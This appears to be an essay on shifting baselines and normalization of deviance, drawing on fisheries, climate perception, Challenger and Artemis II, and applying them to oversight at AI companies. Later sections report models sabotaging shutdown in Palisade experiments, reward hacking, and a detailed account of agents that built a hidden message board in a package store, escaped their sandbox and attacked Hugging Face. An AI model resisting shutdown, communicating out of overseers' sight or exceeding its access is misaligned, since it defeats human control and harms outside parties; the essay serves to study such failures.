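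Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously as data. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed when bluefin tuna, which nobody would buy, got tangled in the nets. By the 1990s bluefin had largely disappeared from the area, and a scientist who began work then could easily have assumed they had never been common.

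### Never knowing and forgetting

Baselines can shift in two ways. In generational amnesia, newcomers never knew the earlier state. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget it and believe things were always as they are now. Sarah Papworth and colleagues drew this distinction in 2009 and reported signs of both in a survey about birds in an English village. They also insisted on independent evidence that conditions had changed, since an old person's memory of better days may just be nostalgia. One of the researchers warns in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge from one generation* (2009) that individual and collective memories can become distorted over time, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

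Interviews with fishers provide striking evidence of generational amnesia. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had once been common, although people who remembered this were still fishing nearby.

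Fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, were similarly divided. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of older beach-seine fishers (who haul nets onto the shore) recognized one shark species as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Some species that earlier fishers had ignored or used only as bait had become the main catch.

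Interviews with fishers may exaggerate the effect, because people tend to remember exceptional catches, but surveys that ask people about birds can be checked against bird counts. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of the syndrome among the British public. It compared hundreds of people's answers about ten local species with historical data, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). Younger people were generally worse at recognizing change, but knowledge and experience of nature helped to close the gap.

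The effect may be weak among specialists. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) describes interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitored birds or set conservation targets in England. Experience made no significant difference to their views of how abundant six species were, had been or should be. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger one found would be too small to matter much in practice. This may be because these people worked with long-running counts and did not have to rely on memory. If so, an organization could replace most of its staff without losing its baseline, as long as it had good records and the new staff read them.

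### How quickly people stop remarking on unusual weather

Personal amnesia can shift a baseline much faster than a change of generations. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 (*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, 2019). For every county and week, they counted the tweets about weather and compared the temperature with that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Because some places had warmed much more than others since then, the researchers could test whether people commented less on unusual temperatures that they had already lived with for some years.

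People commented less on unusual temperatures as they recurred. An unusually cold week drew extra tweets at first, but not after a county had had such cold for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat lost its novelty even faster, though the data on heat were more limited. The pattern suggested that people based their idea of normal weather on the period two to eight years earlier, especially its most recent years.

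Moore and colleagues also tested whether people had stopped remarking on the temperatures because they had adapted, for example by buying heaters or air conditioners. They measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still made it more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on something that continued to bother them. Tweets are a rough guide to what people notice, and the study covered only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues note that floods, fires and storms may be harder to get used to.

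They then applied this moving baseline to climate projections for a future with high emissions. The United States becomes much hotter over the century compared with 1981–2010. But the typical year is only slightly warm compared with what people would by then consider normal, and about a quarter of years are cooler than expected.

People do notice when conditions pass a clear limit. In *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, which used 1,605 survey responses, people whose area had more record-breaking hot days were more likely to rate the heat of 2022 as worse than in earlier years, but these records had no detectable effect on whether they believed in climate change.

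### Experiments on gradual change

Many things in a fishery or a climate vary besides the speed of the decline, so psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of gradual change in the laboratory. Later research has not supported the findings of one such experiment, which had seemed ideal for explaining how organizations drift.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had 76 people check estimates of the money in jars shown in pictures, each holding about $10. The checkers earned a small commission on every estimate they approved, but risked a $5 fine if a random inspection found that an approved estimate was more than 10% off. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round. From round eleven, both groups saw the same $14 estimates. Those who had seen the gradual increase approved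 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the sudden jump.

Max Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one of the paper's studies, and the replication did not confirm the original result. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* page, Bazerman said he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to the page, he never had the raw data for any of the paper's four studies. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one failed replication. The 52% figure should therefore not be used as evidence in an argument about AI companies.

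*The Slippery Slope* (2015), a study of people's own misconduct, proposed that small transgressions lead to larger ones through moral disengagement, in which people excuse what they are doing. Someone who makes excuses has noticed the transgression, so this is closer to normalization of deviance than to a shifting baseline.

Better evidence comes from experiments on how people read charts. In experiments with 799 people, reported in *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu and colleagues showed some participants a graph of a town's temperature over time and showed others only whether its lake had frozen each winter. *Informing the Boiling Frog* explains that the two datasets had matching correlations, so neither showed a stronger trend. People who saw the lake data judged the impact of climate change to be 0.40 standard deviations greater (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), which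 psychologists would call a small to medium effect. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen a temperature graph.

For a company that monitors an AI agent, the equivalent of the lake data might be a weekly record of whether the agent got around a limit, instead of an average safety score. This is easier to grasp, but it leaves out how serious each case was. The effect also depends partly on a misperception, since Liu and colleagues' modelling suggested that binary data made people see a sudden shift in a steady trend.

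### Standards can also become stricter

If people judge what they see by comparison with recent experience, an improvement should make them stricter. David Levari and colleagues found this in experiments published in 2018. They showed people a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Neither warning people about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

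These experiments are evidence against the idea that tolerance always grows. If AI systems misbehaved less each year, reviewers might start to report things they would once have let pass, and the number of reports could stay level while the systems improved. But if people's categories depend on what they usually see, then as misbehaviour becomes more common, reviewers should treat fewer kinds of behaviour as serious anomalies.

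The meaning of "AI safety" has also broadened. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the safety engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the term now covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as damage to mental wellbeing. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls such broadening "concept creep". For instance, "bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child, but came to include single acts, shunning and the behaviour of adults at work.

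Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology, because AI systems can cause harms that older machines could not. They do not say whether the broader meaning is better or worse. The broader meaning suggests that people have become more sensitive to harm from AI in general, which would be unexpected if tolerance were simply growing. However, a company could add mental health to its safety policy while growing used to agents that ignore their limits. Fearnley and Habli also mention a concern in the psychology literature that broadening a concept can trivialize the most severe cases.

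### An alarm that never sounds

A simple model shows how a moving baseline can hide a steady decline, however large it grows. Suppose conditions start at zero and worsen by *d* at each step. After each step, an observer compares conditions with a baseline, which also starts at zero, and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold *θ*. The observer then moves the baseline a fraction *λ* of the way towards current conditions.

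If the gap at one step is *g*, updating the baseline removes *λg* and the next deterioration adds *d*, so the next gap is (1 − *λ*)*g* + *d*. The gap stops growing when the amount removed equals the amount added, at *g* = *d*/*λ*.

With *λ* = 0.25, *d* = 1 and *θ* = 5, the gap approaches 4, so the alarm never sounds. An observer who kept the original baseline would raise the alarm at step 6.

| Step | Conditions (gap from fixed baseline) | Gap from moving baseline |
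|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 6 | 6 (alarm) | 3.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.77 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.99 |

Whether the alarm sounds depends on the speed of the decline, not its total size. In this example, the observer reacts to a steady decline only if conditions worsen by more than *λθ* = 1.25 per step, whereas a single jump of 6 would set off the alarm at once. If the threshold were 3, the observer would react at step 5. But real measurements fluctuate, so a lower threshold would also produce more false alarms, and people who hear many false alarms tend to ignore alarms.

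Real people do not update by a fixed fraction, and AI misbehaviour does not increase by equal steps, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact rule. Moore and colleagues' baseline is a weighted average of the weather from two to eight years earlier. If the climate warmed steadily, the gap from that baseline would settle at the yearly warming multiplied by the average age of the weather in the baseline. People would then feel that the weather was hotter than normal by two to eight years' worth of warming, however long the warming had gone on.

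### How this differs from normalization of deviance

In normalization of deviance, people see the change and approve it. Thiokol's engineers knew that the O-rings were supposed to have no damage, and they calculated how much damage to allow. In a shifting baseline, people do not see the change. The young fishers in the Gulf of California never approved the grouper's decline, because they did not know that it had ever been plentiful.

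One way to tell a shifted baseline from normalized deviance is to ask people what the original standard was. If they don't know, or they describe last year's practice, the baseline has probably shifted. If they know it and can explain why it no longer applies, they have either normalized a deviation or learned something that justifies the change.

Shifting baselines and normalization of deviance need different remedies. People whose baseline has shifted lack information, which an old record, a long-serving colleague or a fixed reference point can supply. More records would have done much less for the managers who cleared *Challenger* for launch, because they already had a history of the O-ring damage and took it as reassurance. Changing how they made decisions might have helped, for example by changing who had to approve an exception or which side had the burden of proof. An organization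 that mistakes normalization of deviance for a shifted baseline could spend a lot of money on dashboards that show managers risks they already know about and have accepted.

The two processes can also reinforce each other. Suppose an AI company bars its coding agents from the open internet. The agents keep finding ways to download software packages, nothing goes wrong, and the security team decides to permit downloads from a few sites. That team knows it has relaxed a rule. An engineer who joins a year later finds the list of permitted sites in the handbook and takes it as the starting point. When the agents reach a new site, the engineer sees only a small addition to the list. An auditor who checks the company against its current handbook will find no violation, because the earlier exception is now part of the standard.

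### Fast hiring and short model generations

AI companies are susceptible to generational amnesia. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that its staff had grown from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in that time. After one year, French-Owen was among the longest-serving 30% of employees. At least two-thirds of the staff could not have seen from the inside how the company handled any model that misbehaved 18 months earlier.

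Rapid hiring does not prove that standards slipped. A newcomer may be the first person to ask why a team ignores an alert. The study of English bird specialists also suggests that experience may matter little where records are good. The risk is greatest for unrecorded knowledge, such as how surprised people were when a model first did something that is now routine.

AI systems also change much faster than fish stocks. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November. If people judge normal behaviour by the last two or three models they used, their baseline could be replaced within a year. That speed is a guess, because no one seems to have measured this for AI as Moore and colleagues did for weather. Frequent releases could also make changes easier to notice, because a user who switches models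 overnight sees the differences all at once.

### Comparing each model with the last one

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its abilities and safety test results. These reports and the accompanying announcements often compare the model's misbehaviour with its predecessor's. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it said that both were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that 2.1% of the model's responses in typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, down from 4.8% for its earlier model o3.

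Such comparisons help customers decide whether to upgrade, and running two models through the same test avoids many of the problems of comparing results from different tests. Both examples also report improvement, so neither is evidence that standards at the two companies were slipping.

Anthropic, however, reports only a relative reduction, not the actual rates. Sonnet 3.7 had a reputation for cheating on programming tests, and a large improvement on an unusually bad model may still leave a model that is worse than older ones. In a hypothetical case where one model games 2% of its tasks and the next games 20%, a 65% reduction would bring the third model down to 7%, still more than three times the first model's rate. OpenAI does report actual rates, and they fell by more than half, but the total number of deceptive responses would still rise if people came to use such models more than 2.3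 times as much.

In the drift model, comparing each release only with the one before it means setting *λ* to 1, so the baseline resets to the latest observation each time. The gap is then never larger than the latest change. If each of ten releases misbehaved 10% more often than the one before it, every report would show a 10% increase, but the tenth release would misbehave about 2.6 times as often as the model that preceded the series.

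AI developers have an advantage over ecologists here, because they can keep old models and run new safety tests on them, while nobody can go back and count the tuna of the 1920s. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists.

An old model is not always a good baseline. A chatbot that could not use a browser never got around a browser restriction, but its perfect record isn't evidence that anyone controlled it well. The designers' stated requirements are a more stable baseline. If they said that an agent must not tamper with its own tests, the baseline is zero cases of tampering, whatever the previous model did.

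## Telling normalization from justified learning

An organization that relaxes about a harmless anomaly may be right to do so. Engineers set many standards before anyone has operated the machine, and experience can show that a standard was stricter than necessary. People also cannot investigate every anomaly. Barkett and colleagues describe how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, before its partial meltdown in 1979, handled small anomalies with informal workarounds because they could not have kept up if they had treated each one as a potential crisis. The workarounds left a dangerous gap between the written procedures and what operators did, but the plant would have produced very little power if it had shut down at every odd reading.

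A change in a standard does not show whether people learned something or got used to a risk. That depends partly on how much they could have learned from their experience.

### What 24 safe flights prove

*Challenger* took off after 24 shuttle flights that had all returned safely. Suppose every flight had the same unknown probability *p* of disaster, and that before the first one an observer considered every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The probability of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each safe flight makes high values of *p* less plausible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives two results:

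- The probability that the next flight fails is 1/(*n* + 2). For *n* = 24 this is 1/26, or about 3.8%.
- There is a 95% probability that *p* is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), which is about 11%.

The same observer would have put the chance of disaster on the first flight at 50%, so the safe flights are evidence, but they help much more in ruling out high risks than in distinguishing between low ones. If NASA management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, 24 safe flights in a row were almost certain. If the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100 was right, the chance of such a run was 79%. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely before the first flight should have given management's only a 56% chance afterwards. To be 95% sure that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, the observer would have needed to see almost 3,000 flights without a loss.

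The 3.8% also depends on the starting assumption that a new rocket is as likely to fail every time as never to fail. Few people think that, and a common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, lowers the figure to 2%.

The calculation also assumes that the next flight is like the earlier ones, but *Challenger* launched in much colder weather. Only seven of the 24 flights had damage in the joints between booster segments, so only those seven tested whether a damaged joint would hold. If the cold made damage almost certain, the relevant record was seven flights without a disaster, and the same formulas give an 11% chance of disaster with an upper bound of 31%. Those figures also assume that damage in the cold would be no worse than before, and Thiokol's tests on chilled rings gave reason to doubt that.

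A more capable AI model breaks the assumption in a similar way. Suppose a developer has run an agent a million times and it has never left its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works. That record is strong evidence about the same agent's next run on similar tasks, but weak evidence about a successor that can find an opening the old model missed. The runs are also not independent, because every copy of a model has the same weights and tends to overlook the same things. And if no task gave the agent a reason to look for a way out, the runs hardly tested the sandbox.

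Survival is evidence of safety only if people would have noticed a failure. The loss of a shuttle is obvious, but an AI agent that copied a password might leave only a line in a log that nobody reads.

### Results that can only reassure

People cannot reasonably expect a test to reassure them whatever the result. Suppose a security team thinks there is a 10% chance that a sandbox has a serious hole, and an 80% chance that a test will find nothing unusual. If a clean result would lower the team's estimate to 5%, an unusual result must raise it to 30%, because the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, must average 10% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%).

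NASA's managers broke this rule with the O-rings. They took flights without damage as evidence that the joint worked, and flights with damage as evidence that it had a safety margin. They could reasonably find a damaged ring reassuring on one point, for instance if gas had burned it less deeply than engineers predicted. But the design allowed no damage, so any damage was still evidence against the joint overall.

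An organization can check for this error before anything goes wrong by writing down, ahead of each test or release, which results would make it tighten a rule. If nobody can name such a result, a good result is no reason to relax the rule either.

### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either by luck or because a safeguard held. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager who, short of time, had skipped an investigation into a possible design flaw in an uncrewed spacecraft. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but the craft could still send its data because the sun happened to be in the right position. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong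 position and the mission failed. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Peter Madsen describe this set-up in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*.

The manager made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

The next experiments tested what people do after a near miss. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Some were told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. In the *Harvard Business Review* account, three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. The experiment's published screenshots show that in one version both groups saw the same failure data,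 and the near-miss group had one extra paragraph.

Driving on might have been reasonable if the earlier storms showed that the rover was sturdier than the data suggested. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer after near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, a manager could quote the same official risk figure and still take bigger risks. The participants were playing a game with no real rover at stake, so the size of the effect may differ in a real control room.

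A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published experiments on hurricane evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2015) shared in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a "resilient" near miss, because people conclude that the system coped. In a "vulnerable" near miss, information about the harm that almost happened makes people more likely to protect themselves next time. Dillon thinks the difference comes mainly from how dangerous the consequences feel, since people's estimates of the likelihood change less.

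An AI company could describe the same event in both ways. "The monitor blocked the agent's attempt to reach customer data" suggests resilience, while "one monitor stood between the agent and customer data" suggests vulnerability. The second wording should produce more caution, but the experiments do not show that it produces the right amount. To judge how much caution is right, the company would need to know how often the monitor misses such attempts.

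### Four conditions at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI simultaneously meet four conditions that preceded the *Challenger* launch, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Each disaster mainly illustrates one or two of these conditions.

Production pressure comes from competition between a handful of companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China, so any safety test that might delay a release becomes an obstacle. False assurance from past success comes from good benchmark scores and uneventful deployments. As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and said their companies put products first.

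The last condition is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification for the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled some of their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues see a similar arrangement in AI, where companies write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. Outsiders also fall further behind each year, because people learn to evaluate advanced models mostly by building them.

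This shows that AI developers are exposed to normalization, but not that it has happened. Many competitive companies with good records and weak regulators may meet the same conditions without having a disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the resignations, the revisions to company safety policies and the difference between benchmark results and safety in use fit normalization but are "also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They also grant that AI developers know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

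One proposed, partial test is to collect successive versions of each company's safety policies and compare the dates of changes with the dates of other events. Changes that follow new safety information would suggest learning, while changes that follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, would suggest normalization.

This test is a good idea because it needs only public documents and no disaster. It will be hard to apply because a major model release often brings both new safety information and new competition in the same week, and because each company has revised its policy only a few times. Barkett and colleagues also expect looser language under normalization and qualified or stronger thresholds under learning, but good evidence can justify loosening a rule. Better signs would be whether the company had said in advance what evidence would justify the change, and whether it had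 ever tightened a rule after bad news as readily as it loosened one after good news.

### Applying the concept before a disaster

Barkett and colleagues concede that normalization can be fully documented only after the failure it predicts. A sceptic might go further and say that people call tolerance "normalization of deviance" only when it has ended badly.

The definition, however, requires only that a standard moves because people approve each departure from it, whether or not a disaster follows. An auditor at NASA in 1985 could have documented this for the O-rings from existing reports, but could not have proved that the next flight would fail. The same process may have happened in many organizations that never had an accident. The concept is therefore more useful for identifying decisions that need fresh evidence than for predicting which of them will be fatal.

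Critics applied the concept of normalization of deviance to one of NASA's decisions in its return to the Moon before anyone knew the outcome, which makes the case a rare test. Orion, the capsule that carries the astronauts, has a heat shield made of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away during re-entry. After the uncrewed Artemis I flight in late 2022, NASA found that chunks of the shield had broken off. NASA's Inspector General reported more than 100 places where the material had worn away differently than expected, and listed the shield among the anomalies that posed significant risks to a crew (NASA OIG, 2024). NASA had not told the public how serious the damage was before that report appeared, nearly a year and a half after the flight.

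Investigators concluded that the Avcoat was not permeable enough, so gas built up inside it during re-entry and cracked it. Artemis I had used a "skip entry", in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then descends. Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026) recounts that NASA considered fitting a more permeable shield to Artemis II but kept the existing one and chose a steeper return so that the capsule would spend less time in the damaging conditions.

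This choice cut the distance Orion could fly after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles, which left fewer options if the weather turned bad at the landing site. It also removed about half of every launch window, an official said in The Space Review. An independent committee agreed with NASA about the cause of the damage.

Charles Camarda, an engineer who had flown on the first shuttle mission after *Columbia*, objected that NASA was using the same shield without first testing the new route on an uncrewed flight, according to Scientific American. NASA invited him to a review meeting, and Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* quotes his reaction that he had seen "the exact behaviors" behind the *Challenger* disaster. Disassociated's *Fears the Artemis II heat shield may not be safe* (2026) relays his view that NASA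 had built simple models that looked quantitative but were not based on physics, and that managers used them to support a conclusion they already wanted.

Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and landed safely on 10 April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026), NASA counted nine spots on the heat shield where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I. NASA (2026) said in October that the shield had performed as expected, though engineers were still testing samples from it.

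The crew's safe return is weak evidence that the decision was right, because even with a 5% chance of losing them, the flight would have succeeded 19 times out of 20. The state of the shield is better evidence, because NASA and Camarda disagreed about whether NASA understood the damage. Before the flight, Orion's program manager, Howard Hu, told National Geographic (*Artemis II's last test*) that some char loss was possible, though not on the scale of Artemis I. The flight could therefore have contradicted NASA's explanation. Instead, the damage fell by about 90%, which supports the explanation, though this was only one flight on the new route.

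Artemis II looks more like learning than the O-ring decisions did. NASA identified a cause, gave up half of its launch opportunities to reduce the danger, and got the result it had predicted. By contrast, O-ring damage became more common after NASA changed the leak test. But Camarda's point about the burden of proof still holds despite the good outcome, because the first test of the new route had people on board. NASA plans to use more permeable Avcoat from Artemis III onwards, which suggests it has not accepted nine damaged spots as its new standard. If it dropped that plan because Artemis II went well, the case that it had normalized the damage would be much stronger.

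### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

AI researchers faced a similar choice between explanations when models sabotaged their own shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* that some models did this in up to 97% of trials in some conditions, even when told not to interfere. Critics replied that ambiguous prompts might explain some of the results, according to Barry's (2025) news summary, *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*.

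Clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance, but Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes the researchers as concluding that even strict wording "often does not eliminate" it. They also argued that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions.

Two other findings fit the ambiguity explanation less well. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later version of the research covering more than 100,000 trials, found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was moved into the system prompt. If the resistance came only from ambiguity about which instruction took priority, the move should have made them more likely to obey. Resistance also rose when the prompt included a statement that the model would never run again. That might reflect a drive to survive, or the wording might have led models to imitate stories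 about machines that fear death.

The new title points to another possibility, that training models to finish tasks makes them push past obstacles. The Week's *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'* reported that Palisade itself said nobody had a robust explanation.

Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the behaviour but not all of it. A developer that accepts this can learn from the experiments by rewriting its instructions, repeating the test and keeping the rule that the model must allow shutdown. Google DeepMind's finding that explicit shutdown directions eliminated the resistance in three models is useful because it gives others a fix they can check. A developer would be normalizing the behaviour if it labelled the cases "prompt problems" and stopped counting them, because it would not find out if that explanation stopped being true.

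### Familiar labels

Labelling an anomaly can make people think they understand it before they do. NASA's engineers called foam damage "in-family" because they had seen it before, and AI researchers can use the term "reward hacking" in the same way. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers investigate anomalous behaviour systematically instead of absorbing it "into an existing risk category".

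The term "reward hacking" may be accurate, but it describes only what an agent was after, not which limits it crossed or whom it could have hurt. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. That was reward hacking, and so is editing a test file on the developer's own computer to make a broken program pass. A team that had spent years watching agents edit test files would know very little about how to contain one that attacks another company.

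Before filing a new case under an existing label, a safety team could check that the usual fix would have stopped it, that the agent needed no ability that earlier cases did not involve, and that an earlier case was at least as harmful. If the new case fails any of these checks, the team should investigate it as a new anomaly, even if it keeps the label.

Treating every variation as new can also hide a shared cause. Fifty kinds of cheating, each with its own entry, might all come from a training method that rewards high scores however the model gets them. A common label makes that pattern easier to spot, so the best record would contain both the label and the limit that each agent crossed.

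### Security failure or alignment failure

People disagree about how to classify the Hugging Face attack for much the same reason. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan treat it and similar incidents mainly as security failures. The two computer scientists are known for viewing AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

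Their case starts from the claim that known control methods would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI had not applied them adequately. "Control" here means limiting what an agent can do even if it misbehaves, while "alignment" means giving it the right aims. A practical advantage of control is that no one has to determine whether an agent is confused or malicious, since neither kind can use a network connection that does not exist.

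Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small damage. If this is right, the incidents were the visible, survivable warnings people need, and a company that responds with better containment is learning from them.

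They don't claim that the problem is solved. They want more research on controlling capable agents, tools that make known techniques easier to use, and changes in how companies are run so that staff use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They would build defences against specific dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, in place of a general fear of rogue agents. They admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

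Many alignment researchers are more pessimistic. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, these researchers expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, so that loss-of-control incidents become more common and more damaging. Better containment may close one route while the agents go on trying others. An alignment researcher could add that the agents people catch will always seem clumsy, because the ones that hide their traces well go unseen. And if companies skipped easy precautions, there is little reason to expect them to adopt difficult ones in time.

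*AI is not normal technology*, a response to the original essay, objects to the essay's leap from the gradual arrival of AI's effects to continuity with past technologies. Similarly, a run of small incidents is reassuring about the next model only if that model resembles the ones that caused them.

The two sides disagree about quantities that researchers could measure. The expected number of breaches is roughly *N* × *a* × *b*, where *N* is the number of agent runs, *a* is the share of runs in which an agent tries to cross a limit, and *b* is the share of those attempts that succeed. Better alignment lowers *a*, and better control lowers *b*. If companies ran ten times as many agents and attempts became twice as common, *b* would have to fall by 95% to keep the number of breaches the same. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up. The alignment researchers'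 view implies that more capable agents will make better attempts, which would raise *b* too.

Public incident counts cannot settle this because they mix all three quantities and omit undetected incidents. A better study would put successive models in the same sealed environment, give them the same tasks, and count all attempts, successful or not. Researchers could leave some tempting openings and watch them with a second monitor hidden from the agents. If the ordinary monitor caught a shrinking share of the attempts as models improved, that would directly support the alignment researchers' fear of concealment.

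Kapoor and Narayanan's view would gain support if companies with good containment went through several generations of more capable models without a serious breach, and the hidden monitor found no growth in concealed attempts. Serious breaches at companies that had properly applied the known methods would weaken the view. The Hugging Face attack is not evidence of this kind, because OpenAI had not applied those methods.

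## The warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Better containment might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff also had chances to step in. They noticed agents breaking the limits on their work at least three times between late May and early July 2026, before the attack began on 11 July. Most public information about who saw what comes from two OpenAI documents dated 26 August, a technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

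OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, and it meant most of them to work in isolation from one another. Some had no internet access and others had restricted access. The attack came from a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, for which OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its public products to see what the models could do without them. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous skill, but only if the sandbox contains the models. The agents left one another notes in an internal store of software packages, used flaws in that store to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face using exposed login details and further flaws.

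### What staff saw before the attack

The notes began as requests for help. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in the package store asking whether any other agent had it. Agents that found the note answered it and left their own, and the store gradually became a message board, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not identify the team or explain how the team interpreted what it saw.

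According to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, about two weeks after the team's observation. A model of that description later drove most of the attack, and OpenAI acknowledges that the message board and the route to the internet were available while it trained the model. Some agents also earned rewards during training for solving tasks by out-of-bounds methods. Ignoring the anomaly in May therefore probably helped to produce a model that was better at escaping.

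On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before, but the responders apparently did not discover this until July.

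Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked the store out of service. Staff investigated the next day, found that agents had taken control of it, and took it offline. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and rebuilt the store, which incidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day and had a new message board by that evening.

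### The attack and its discovery

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got in, but it did not know who it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data.

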